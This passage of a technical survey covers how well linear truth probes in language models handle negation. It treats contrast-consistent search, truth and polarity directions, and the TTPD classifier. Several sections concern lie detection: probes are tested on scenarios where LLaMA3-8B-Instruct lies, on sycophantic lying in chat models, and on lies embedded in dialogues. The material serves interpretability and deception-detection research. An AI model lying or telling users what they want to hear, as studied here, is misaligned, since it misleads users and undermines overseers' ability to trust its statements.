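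Bao and colleagues also read each model at only one layer. They chose the layer where true and false statements separated best relative to the spread within each class, pooling plain, negated and compound statements. This criterion favours layers where plain and negated statements separate in the same direction, because opposite directions cancel in the pooled data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer was 12. Poulis and colleagues later found that $t_P$ and $t_G$ account for about equal shares of the truth-related variance at that layer in the instruct version. Probes trained on plain statements should therefore be close to the point where they switch between classifying negated statements correctly and reversing them, so a mixed result across topics is unsurprising. A few layers earlier, the probes would have failed on negated statements, and in the middle layers the model would have looked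 consistent, at least on city sentences.

So the eight models may differ in how consistently they represent truth, or partly in how far they have processed the negation by the chosen layer. The comparison also mixes model size with model generation, since Llama-3.1 had different and much more extensive training than Llama-2. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a more flexible probe does not solve the problem, since the neural network failed where the linear probes did.

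### The effect of fine-tuning

Comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself removes several of these confounds. Laubrock tested two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock asked each model whether a statement was true or false, and the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The probes were trained on plain city sentences and tested on negated ones. Scores are in $d'$, a measure from psychology that is 0 at chance and negative when a probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. It is calculated from AUROC as $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

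| Model | $d'$ before fine-tuning | $d'$ after fine-tuning | AUROC equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | +0.69 | 0.18 → 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | +3.05 | 0.16 → 0.98 |

The statements, architecture, layer and probing method were the same in each pair, so the change must come from the model. This supports Bao and colleagues' claim better than their own comparison does. But a simple difference in capability doesn't explain the change, because both base models already judged plain city sentences almost perfectly. Fine-tuning changed how the activations at the end of the prompt reflected a fact combined with "not".

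Fine-tuning on such judgments is a plausible cause. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false in OLMo's fine-tuning data, and estimated about 2,300 in Apertus's, many of them mathematical and often with negations. But this is only a correlation in two models, and Apertus improved far more than OLMo despite having a similar number of examples in a larger dataset.

The reversal occurs in the base models at this depth, so it isn't confined to early layers. The largest model in any of these tests is Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, so the evidence that transfer improves with model size comes from models well behind the current ones.

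### Negation compared with other changes of wording

Probes also fail when statements are altered in ways other than negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos or stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French or Spanish, or put them in the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also used an automatic tool to negate the statements. If negation were just another unfamiliar wording, it should reduce probes' performance in the same way as the other changes.

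Unlike in the transfer tests, they trained a new probe on each altered version of the data and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A low score therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on the original statements no longer works. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any alteration. Typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how improbable the altered text was under the model. Translation also lowered it, but without making the text measurably less probable.

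Negation did not affect the AUROC of either linear or neural-network probes. Haller and colleagues infer that the representations are robust to negation, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported were a problem with the trained probes. Bao and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

A probe retrained only on negated statements cannot show that the model applied the negation. When every statement is negated, each one is true exactly when its core statement, the version without "not", is false. If the model had worked out only the truth of the core statement and ignored "not", a new probe could still score perfectly, because training would give the probe's weights the opposite sign. The score would be the same even if no one had switched the labels after negating the statements.

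An analogy that Levinstein and Herrmann use to make a point about belief also fits this case. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of what he predicts. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them.

The third method in the same study points to this problem. Haller and colleagues showed the model six worked examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and used the probability of its answer as the score. Nothing reverses the sign of that score afterward. The score dropped noticeably on negated statements, even though the model assigned them no lower probability than the plain ones. We can't determine from the retrained probes whether the model failed to apply the negation or applied it but failed to use the result in its answer.

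The same caveat applies to Laubrock's near-perfect scores from probes trained only on negated statements. Laubrock concluded from these scores that the combination of fact and negation is available at the end of the prompt in every model. But the scores would also fit activations that carry only the fact, which is a real possibility in the two base models where probes trained on plain sentences gave reversed answers on negated ones.

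Even so, the comparison shows that negation differs from typos and translation, which weaken the separation between true and false statements in a way no choice of probe fully repairs. Negation leaves the separation intact but can reverse its direction. This also resolves the apparent conflict over whether the model or the probe is at fault, because both contribute. The model's activations contain at least one feature that reverses with negation, and training a probe only on plain statements does not prevent it from relying on that feature.

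Words other than "not" can also reverse the separation, as when "larger" becomes "smaller" in the number sentences. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on five other types of truth, well below chance. A probe trained on all the types together scored high on each, much as one trained on both plain and negated statements works on both. Post-training had the opposite effect to the one in OLMo and Apertus. In chat models, more than in base models, probes had trouble transferring between those five types of truth and sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

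### Forms of negation other than "not"

These experiments provide little evidence about negation in general, because nearly all of them attach "not" or "n't" to the main verb. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* is broader in other respects, covering 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and plain and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. But it lists its restriction to simple "not" as a limitation. Common probes transferred poorly between its three topics, even when trained on both plain and negated statements. The main scores combine the two kinds of statement and also penalise probes for labelling statements about invented entities as true or false, so the poor transfer isn't clear evidence about negation either.

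Other forms could separate explanations that "not" leaves tangled together. All four of the following statements are true.

| Statement | Are the main terms closely associated? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Australia. | no | yes |
| Napoleon never ruled Japan. | no | no |
| Helium is unreactive. | yes | no |
| It is not the case that Paris is not in France. | yes | yes |

A probe that relied only on word associations would accept the statements about helium and France and reject the other two. Success on words with "un-" would therefore be weak evidence that a probe handles negation, because a model can learn to associate helium with "unreactive" without negating "reactive".

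If the model reverses the association whenever the word "not" occurs, a probe reading the result would correctly accept "Paris is not in Australia" but wrongly reject the sentence with "never" and the double negation, where the two negations should cancel. Only a probe that reads truth would accept all four. The plain and negated city sentences can't distinguish this rule from truth, even when a probe trains on both, because none of them contains more than one "not" or any other kind of negation.

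## Probes trained to give a statement and its negation opposite answers

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without the truth labels that supervised training on plain and negated statements requires. It uses negation as the training signal instead. CCS trains the probe on contrast pairs, which are two versions of a statement that must have opposite truth values, and the probe has to give the two versions opposite answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS for cases where people can't judge whether a model's output is true.

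### How contrast-consistent search works

A contrast pair can be a sentence and its negation. Burns and colleagues mostly used a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In both cases a probe could produce opposite answers just by detecting the "not" or the "No". To prevent this, CCS centres the two groups of activations by subtracting each group's average.

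The probe is linear, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the centred activation. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its outputs for the two members of a pair, the loss that training minimizes is

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The squared sum is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the lower of the two outputs towards 0. Here are some possible outputs for "Paris is in France" ($p^+$) and "Paris is not in France" ($p^-$):

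| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss stays at 0.05 when the right and wrong answers are swapped, so CCS can't distinguish truth from its reverse. Burns and colleagues used labels at the end to choose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

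### What the method should find

In the truth-and-polarity model, an affirmative statement with truth value $\tau$ has the centred activation $x^+ = \tau t_G + \tau t_P$. Its negation has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so the two sign changes cancel in the $t_P$ term:

$$x^- = -\tau t_G + \tau t_P, \qquad x^+ + x^- = 2\tau t_P, \qquad x^+ - x^- = 2\tau t_G.$$

The outputs of a linear probe add up to 1 exactly when the two scores $\theta \cdot x + b$ are opposite, which requires

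$$\tau\,(\theta \cdot t_P) + b = 0.$$

Some affirmative statements in the data are true and some are false, so this has to hold for both $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = -1$, which requires $b = 0$ and $\theta \cdot t_P = 0$. The probe's output therefore doesn't change along $t_P$, and the confidence term rules out $\theta \cdot t_G = 0$. If the two directions are orthogonal, the only solution in their plane is $t_G$ or its reverse. If they aren't, the solution is the part of $t_G$ perpendicular to $t_P$, which still separates true from false in the same direction for both polarities.

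When $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, a probe trained on plain statements, $\theta = (1, 2)$, reverses on negated ones. A true affirmative statement lies at $(1, 2)$ and its negation at $(-1, 2)$. This probe gives them scores of 5 and 3, so its outputs are 0.99 and 0.95 and its CCS loss is 1.80. With $\theta = (3, 0)$, the scores are 3 and −3, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is 0.002.

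So in theory CCS finds the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of labelled plain and negated statements. But the derivation assumes that only truth changes sign between the two statements in a pair.

### Low loss with chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b. They used the statements about scientific facts and companies from their supervised tests and paired each with its negation.

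| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The probe at layer 60 gave affirmative statements an average output of 0.968, so it called almost all of them true, although only about half are. It called almost all of the negated statements false. Its answers are consistent and confident, but they depend only on whether the sentence is negated. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across all training runs. Even these figures are inflated, because choosing the better of two readings of the probe's output raises the accuracy of guessing to about 52% on a few hundred pairs.

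The probe at layer 52 failed differently. Its loss was so low that nearly all its outputs must have been close to 0 or 1, so it classified roughly 39% of the affirmative statements as true. It divided the pairs in a way that was unrelated to truth and did not simply track the presence of "not".

Centring was meant to hide the negation at layers 60 and 56, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that this normalization was ineffective and that a more sophisticated one would probably work better. But centring only hides negation from linear probes, and the probe behind these figures was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units. After centring, a linear probe's scores $\theta \cdot x$ average zero over both the affirmative and the negated statements, and a bias shifts both averages equally. To get average outputs of 0.968 and 0.035, a linear probe would need a few extreme negative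 scores to balance the rest of the group averaging 0.968, and a few extreme positive scores to balance the rest of the other group.

A neural network can more easily recover a statement's polarity, meaning whether it is negated. Centring removes the negation direction but leaves truth and core truth. Polarity is the product of these two, which a hidden layer can compute. Levinstein and Herrmann also divided by the standard deviations, but this doesn't change the sign of the product.

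The use of a nonlinear probe may not fully explain the results. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods with similar outcomes, though they give no figures for a linear probe, and detecting negation can't explain the result at layer 52. A linear probe could also have reached a low loss without finding truth, because it would have had thousands of weights and only several hundred pairs to fit, so it could have divided the training pairs in many different ways. The type of model may matter too. GPT-J, the only one of the six models in Burns and colleagues' tests that, like LLaMA, processes text strictly from left to right, had the lowest CCS accuracy, at 61.7%.

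Linear probes without a bias have done much better on simple facts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* trained them on centred activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using 30 random starting points for each dataset. They averaged 99% accuracy on city statements and at least 99% on Spanish vocabulary. This shows that CCS can find truth, but the model, layer and statements differ from Levinstein and Herrmann's. At least some of the pairs also differ in an answer word rather than in the presence of "not". Running the same linear probe on Levinstein and Herrmann's pairs would be a much cleaner test.

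### Whether coherence can single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better normalization would not save the method, because truth isn't the only property that obeys the negation rule. For any statement $x$, any property $P$ and any probability function,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Let $P$ be "commonly believed". A probe could then give $x$ the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and give the negation of $x$ the remainder. Its outputs would always add up to 1, yet it would not be measuring truth.

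This example works only if the probe treats the two members of a pair differently. "Scandium has the atomic number 21" is true, but most people have no opinion about it. Neither this statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that tested every sentence for that property would output 0 for both, violating the rule that the two answers must be opposite. A particular person's beliefs are a more serious alternative to truth. Someone with a firm and consistent view on every statement accepts exactly one member of each pair, so a probe could test every sentence for whether that person believes it and have a perfect CCS loss.

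Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, coded as 1 or 0, a probe that outputs $h$ for one member of the pair and $1 - h$ for the other has zero loss, because its outputs add up to 1 and the lower one is 0.

The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could compute these outputs, which would require the activations to contain the XOR of $h$ and the difference within the pair. Marks found such XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, including "Alice" XOR "not". A linear probe for this XOR would give a sentence and its negation opposite answers, but its output would otherwise depend only on which name came before them.

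Farquhar and colleagues then showed that CCS does find such features in practice. They gave Chinchilla-70B each film review twice, once labelled "positive" and once "negative", and ended both versions with the same random word, "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, while many of them identified the random word perfectly. In another experiment they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that those probes may only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

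Collin Burns has replied, according to Farquhar and colleagues, that a model will contain only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs may be roughly consistent.

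The negation rule may also contribute less to CCS's successes than the method's name suggests. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* removed one term of the loss at a time on five datasets where the full method worked. Probes trained only for confidence still averaged 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained only for consistency averaged 60% to 70%. Any direction along which the activations hardly vary satisfies the consistency term, since all outputs are then near 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with a lot of variation, and in these datasets the difference within pairs was often the main source of variation. With plain negations, training for confidence alone could fail, because it would tend to select $t_P$ wherever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

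The proposed remedy looks for directions along which the sum of the two activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. This problem has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point and that also ranks the candidate directions. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top-ranked direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% at best for CCS.

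*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that centring removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping the activations into clusters and normalizing each one separately, which improved the accuracy of CCS in several settings.

### Polarity-aware CCS on safe and harmful statements

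A probe's coherence can also serve as a measurement. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained an ordinary linear CCS probe on the results. This gives four outputs per pair, $a_{yes}$ and $a_{no}$ for the safe statement and $b_{yes}$ and $b_{no}$ for the harmful one. From these they calculate two scores, Polar Consistency (PC) and the Contradiction Index (CI):

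$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{yes} - b_{no})^2 + (a_{no} - b_{yes})^2\big] \cdot \text{sign}(a_{yes} - b_{yes}) \cdot \text{sign}(b_{no} - a_{no}),$$

$$CI = a_{yes}\, b_{yes} + a_{no}\, b_{no}.$$

If accepting the safe statement is equivalent to rejecting the harmful one, both scores should be near zero. The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last is for a probe that has learned nothing.

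| Pattern | $a_{yes}$ | $a_{no}$ | $b_{yes}$ | $b_{no}$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts safe, rejects harmful | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts harmful, rejects safe | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

PC is close to zero for both a coherent probe and an uninformative one, and neither score shows which of two opposite statements the probe labels true. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements.

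The experiments covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset contains 625 pairs that use "not", which appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence barely predicts the label. Another dataset mixes negations with rephrasings. A control version of the "not" dataset replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". For the larger models, this replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Between the "not" and mixed datasets, PC differed by only 0.030 and CI by 0.073.

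In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers, compared with 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and contradicted themselves less than base models. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) report in an extended version that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had accuracies above 80% and a CI below 0.4. They also found that GPT-2 Large separated the statements moderately well, but the separation disappeared when "ttt" replaced "not". A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on hate speech showed much the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not", so its separation probably did not depend on the negation.

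These results provide little evidence about truth. Many of the statements are value judgements, and a probe could separate them by how acceptable they are to say. Some pairs in the "not" dataset also aren't strict negations. For example, "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is paired with "Women excel in leadership roles", and a probe could identify the safe statement from the word "excel" alone. Even at layers with an accuracy of 75% or more, the median CI in the larger models was 0.41, not far below 0.5, the value for a probe that has learned nothing.

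### Constraints on "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency constraints and described how "and" and "or" could help identify which of a probe's two answers means "true" without using labels. If a trained probe gives statements $A$ and $B$ different answers, one of them should be true and the other false. "A and B" must then be false, so the probe's answer to the conjunction is its answer for "false". This assumes that the model can evaluate conjunctions. They did not test the idea, and none of the other CCS studies here trained or tested a probe with constraints on connectives.

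Probability theory supplies the constraints:

$$P(A \wedge B) \le \min(P(A), P(B)), \qquad P(A \wedge B) + P(A \vee B) = P(A) + P(B).$$

A probe that outputs 0 for true statements and 1 for false ones satisfies the equation but not the inequality. If $A$ is true and $B$ is false, it outputs 0 for $A$ but 1 for "A and B", although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

The constraints would also have exposed the probes in LLaMA 30b that merely detected negation, but only with the right sentences. Such a probe might output 1 for any sentence without a "not" and 0 for any sentence with one.

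| Statement | Probe's output | Output its answers to the parts require |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and not B | 0 | 0 |
| not A and not B | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| not A or not B | 0 | 0 |
| A or not B | 0 | 1 |

This probe passes every test with conjunctions and fails only on a disjunction of an affirmative and a negated statement, so adding "and" sentences to CCS would not have ruled it out.

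Even a complete set of constraints would leave many alternatives to truth. There are 1,024 ways to label ten unrelated statements true or false, and truth tables extend each labeling to all compound statements without contradiction. The constraints can narrow these down only if the statements are related, as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" are, or if few of the labelings correspond to a direction in the model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann also expect the full probability axioms to exclude some properties without coming close to isolating truth. Farquhar and colleagues think extra constraints could eliminate distractions like "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a person the model simulates, which can be just as consistent as the truth.

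## Measuring separate directions for truth and polarity

CCS uses no truth labels, but Bürger and colleagues labelled every statement for both truth and polarity and fitted the two-direction model directly to the activations.

The statements cover six topics: where cities are, what Spanish words mean, where inventors lived, which class an animal belongs to, which symbol a chemical element has, and general facts. Most come from earlier papers. Each topic has a set of plain statements and a set of negated ones, twelve in total. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the activations come from layer 12, at the full stop ending each statement.

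Let $a_{ij}$ be the activation for statement $j$ in set $i$, and $\mu_i$ the average activation of that set. With truth $\tau_{ij}$ and polarity $s_i$ coded as ±1, the model is

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij} s_i\, t_P.$$

Least-squares regression picks the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the total squared distance between the two sides. If every topic has equal numbers of the four kinds of statement, the solution needs only averages:

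$$t_G = \tfrac14\big[(m_{AT} - m_{AF}) + (m_{NT} - m_{NF})\big], \qquad t_P = \tfrac14\big[(m_{AT} - m_{AF}) - (m_{NT} - m_{NF})\big].$$

Here $m_{AT}$ is the average activation for the true affirmative statements, $m_{NF}$ is the average for the false negated ones, and so on. Removing $\mu_i$ also removes the negation direction.

### The two-dimensional subspace

True and false statements separated along both directions as the model predicts.

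A regression set up to fit two directions always returns two, so Bürger and colleagues also counted directions without fixing the number in advance. They averaged the true and false statements separately within each set, which removes most of the variation between individual sentences, and ran a principal component analysis on the centred averages. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Affirmative statements alone gave one large component. Affirmative and negated statements together gave two, and adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not produce a third.

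Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in the base and instruct versions of LLaMA3-8B, in LLaMA2-13B-chat and in Gemma-7B-Instruct, and the published version of their paper adds Mistral-7B. Their title calls truth "universal" in the sense that the models share this structure, though each has its own $t_G$ and $t_P$. All of them are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the structure also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage that activations pass through on the way to the middle layers.

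### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues built a truth classifier on this result and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. The name is easy to misread, because the "polarity direction" in it is the negation direction and not $t_P$. Training has four steps:

1. Centre each set of activations and estimate $t_G$ with the regression above. The regression also returns $t_P$, which TTPD does not use.
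2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Its weights are the polarity direction.
3. Project every activation onto $t_G$ and onto the polarity direction, which reduces thousands of numbers to two.
4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from those two numbers.

The polarity direction carries no information about truth, so it may seem odd to include it. The reason is that a new statement arrives alone, with no set average to subtract, and negated statements as a group may sit higher or lower along $t_G$ than affirmative ones. Suppose the projections are as follows:

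| Statement | Projection onto $t_G$ | Projection onto polarity direction | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| false, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| true, negated | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| false, negated | −1 | −1 | 0 |

No cutoff on the first column separates true statements from false ones, because a false affirmative statement and a true negated one both score 1. Subtracting the polarity projection lets a cutoff of 1 classify all four correctly. The projection onto $t_P$ couldn't replace the polarity projection, because within either polarity it is high for half of the statements and low for the other half.

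TTPD therefore assumes that every text is either affirmative or negated. Bürger named the recognition of texts that are neither as an open problem.

Later implementations don't always follow step 1. The version in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* subtracts one overall average and then computes

$$\theta_t = (\bar X^\top \bar X)^{-1} \bar X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $\bar X$ are the centred activations and $y$ holds the truth labels. This regression predicts labels from activations, while the original predicts activations from labels. In the earlier example where truth shifts activations along $(1, 0)$ and topic along $(1, 1)$, the original regression returns $(1, 0)$ and this one returns $(1, -1)$. A poor transfer score for this version therefore doesn't tell us how well the original would have done.

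### Accuracy on statements and on lies

TTPD classified simple statements as true or false with about 94% accuracy. The harder test used 52 realistic scenarios by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was given some preliminary context, then either answered honestly or lied. In the first version of the work, TTPD detected the lies with 95 ± 2% accuracy, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. Bürger and colleagues' slides give a revised TTPD figure of 93.8 ± 1.5%, and the published abstract gives 94% for both simple statements and lies.

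All three classifiers were trained on both plain and negated statements, so a lack of negated examples can't explain the gap. Logistic regression can use any feature that helps on the training topics, including features that don't carry over to a dialogue. TTPD is less able to use such features because it classifies from only two numbers.

The margins of error describe how much accuracy varied when the classifier was retrained on different random subsets of the data. They don't include the uncertainty from having so few scenarios. If each scenario contributes one reply, an accuracy of 94% on 52 replies has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The replies also come from a single model, and the first author sorted them by hand into honest replies and lies. These limitations don't cast doubt on the 15-point lead over logistic regression, but they make the difference between 95% and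 93.8% meaningless.

The scenarios also say little about negation, because the overall accuracy doesn't separate lies phrased as denials from other lies.

### Finding $t_P$ without polarity labels

Vicidomini repeated the geometric part of the analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact in all four forms and testing on facts not used in the estimate. The affirmative axis ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.079), while $t_G$ scored 0.954 on the same statements. The model therefore held the information needed to judge them, but the affirmative axis was the wrong direction for reading it.

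The cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions shows how the lengths $g$ of $t_G$ and $p$ of $t_P$ compare. If the affirmative and negated directions are equally long, $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal, and

$$\frac{g^2 - p^2}{g^2 + p^2} = -0.415, \qquad \frac{p^2}{g^2} = \frac{1.415}{0.585} \approx 2.42, \qquad \frac{p}{g} \approx 1.56.$$

Vicidomini then looked for the main direction without using labels for which statements were negated. He took pairs of true and false statements that differed by one word, some affirmative and some negated, and computed the difference between the activations in each pair. He then used singular value decomposition to find the direction along which these differences were largest overall. This direction was almost exactly aligned with $t_P$, with a cosine of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for $t_G$.

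The algebra explains this. An affirmative pair differs by $2(t_G + t_P)$ and a negated pair by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Singular value decomposition depends on the sum of the products $d\,d^\top$ over all differences $d$. With equal numbers of both kinds among $n$ pairs, the cross terms cancel:

$$\sum d\,d^\top = 4n\,\big(t_G t_G^\top + t_P t_P^\top\big).$$

The procedure orders the two orthogonal directions by squared length alone. $t_P$ is 1.56 times as long as $t_G$, so it accounts for about 71% of the total squared length and comes first. The match is approximate because the ratio is from layer 14 and the decomposition is from layer 15. In a layer where $t_G$ is longer, the same procedure would return $t_G$ first. The order therefore doesn't show which direction the model computed earlier or relies on more.

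The dominant axis of the differences is $t_P$. Vicidomini describes it as polarity, but both members of a pair have the same polarity, so subtracting one from the other cancels the negation direction. The procedure needs no polarity labels. It needs no truth labels either, since swapping the two members of a pair turns $d$ into $-d$ and leaves $d\,d^\top$ unchanged. Someone still has to know the facts to write the pairs.

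### Association and text probability as rival readings of $t_P$

If $t_P$ represents the truth of the core statement, then a model computes the truth of "Paris is in Australia" even while reading a sentence that denies it. Marks and Tegmark's suggestion of "close association" requires only that some words go together. Text probability could also explain $t_P$, since in LLaMA-2-70B it too correlates positively with truth for plain city sentences (0.85) and negatively for negated ones (−0.63).

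To compare these correlations with probe results, one can convert them to AUROC. If half the statements are true and the scores within each class follow normal distributions of equal width, a correlation $r$ corresponds to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\, r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

| Score used to rank the statements | AUROC, plain | AUROC, negated |
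|---|---|---|
| text probability, city sentences (converted) | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| text probability, Spanish vocabulary (converted) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| affirmative axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B (measured by Vicidomini) | 0.98 | 0.08 |

A detector that responded only to plausible text would produce about the same pair of scores as the affirmative axis, although the models and sentences differ and real log probabilities are unlikely to be exactly normal. The reversal alone is therefore not evidence that a model evaluates the core statement.

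The direction $t_G$ is much less exposed to this objection, because it ranks negated statements correctly, while text probability ranks them backwards. In a comment on the blog post *how well do truth probes generalise*, an author of *The Geometry of Truth* therefore recommends using the negated datasets to tell truth from likelihood. The datasets work well for that, but badly for telling likelihood from core truth, since those two go up and down together in both polarities.

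The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "likely", their dataset of non-factual text, come closer to isolating plausibility. These probes tracked truth only where true text is probable, so the model represents plausibility along a direction other than $t_G$.

Marks and Tegmark found that a direction learned from "likely", a dataset of text with no truth value, had a large effect on LLaMA-2-13B's judgments of truth. Adding the mass-mean direction from "likely" to the activations of false Spanish sentences moved the model 0.70 of the way towards its answers for true ones, compared with 0.85 for the direction from plain and negated cities. Subtracting the two directions from the activations of true sentences moved it 0.54 and 0.97 of the way towards its answers for false ones. The effect of the "likely" direction surprised Marks and Tegmark, who suggest that the strong correlation between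 truth and probability in the Spanish sentences (0.95) may be responsible.

All of these interventions used Spanish sentences without negation. Repeating the experiment on negated sentences would be informative, because a plausibility direction should push the answers the wrong way there. Another test would hold core truth constant by comparing negated sentences that all have a false core statement but differ in probability. If their activations moved along $t_P$ with probability, then $t_P$ would at least partly contain plausibility. I would not expect the tests to single out one feature, since $t_P$ may well be a sum of core truth, association and plausibility. The regression collects every feature whose relation to truth reverses with "not".

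### Whether $t_G$ is elementary

The same suspicion applies to $t_G$. In an online discussion of the work, a reader named Kretschmar asked Bürger whether $t_G$ is an elementary feature that the model uses or a linear combination of several features, such as "true XOR French" and "true AND at the end of a sentence". Kretschmar worried, as Marks had about XORs, that a probe that relies on such a combination could fail on new kinds of text.

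Bürger conceded that this can't be ruled out, because nobody can test every change in the data. Bürger defended $t_G$ by arguing that it comes from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, but still works reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, other final tokens such as "!", and the lies in the 52 scenarios. Bürger considered the scenarios the most significant change, but agreed that high confidence would require many more tests. Bürger also doubted, in passing, whether elementary features exist at all.

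Kretschmar's two examples would fail differently. A component for "true AND at the end of a sentence" becomes constant in the middle of a sentence, rather than reversing as an XOR component does. The probe therefore loses some signal, but the rest still points the right way. If the probe still works when "!" replaces the full stop, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on one punctuation mark, but not that it works in French.

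*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* turned the statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics into short dialogues and tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. Linear probes trained on the bare statements worked well when the dialogue ended with the lie but very poorly when more conversation followed it. TTPD failed in much the same way. Adding a fixed closing request to check the conversation for lies greatly improved transfer between short and long dialogues. A control request to count letters also helped, but less.

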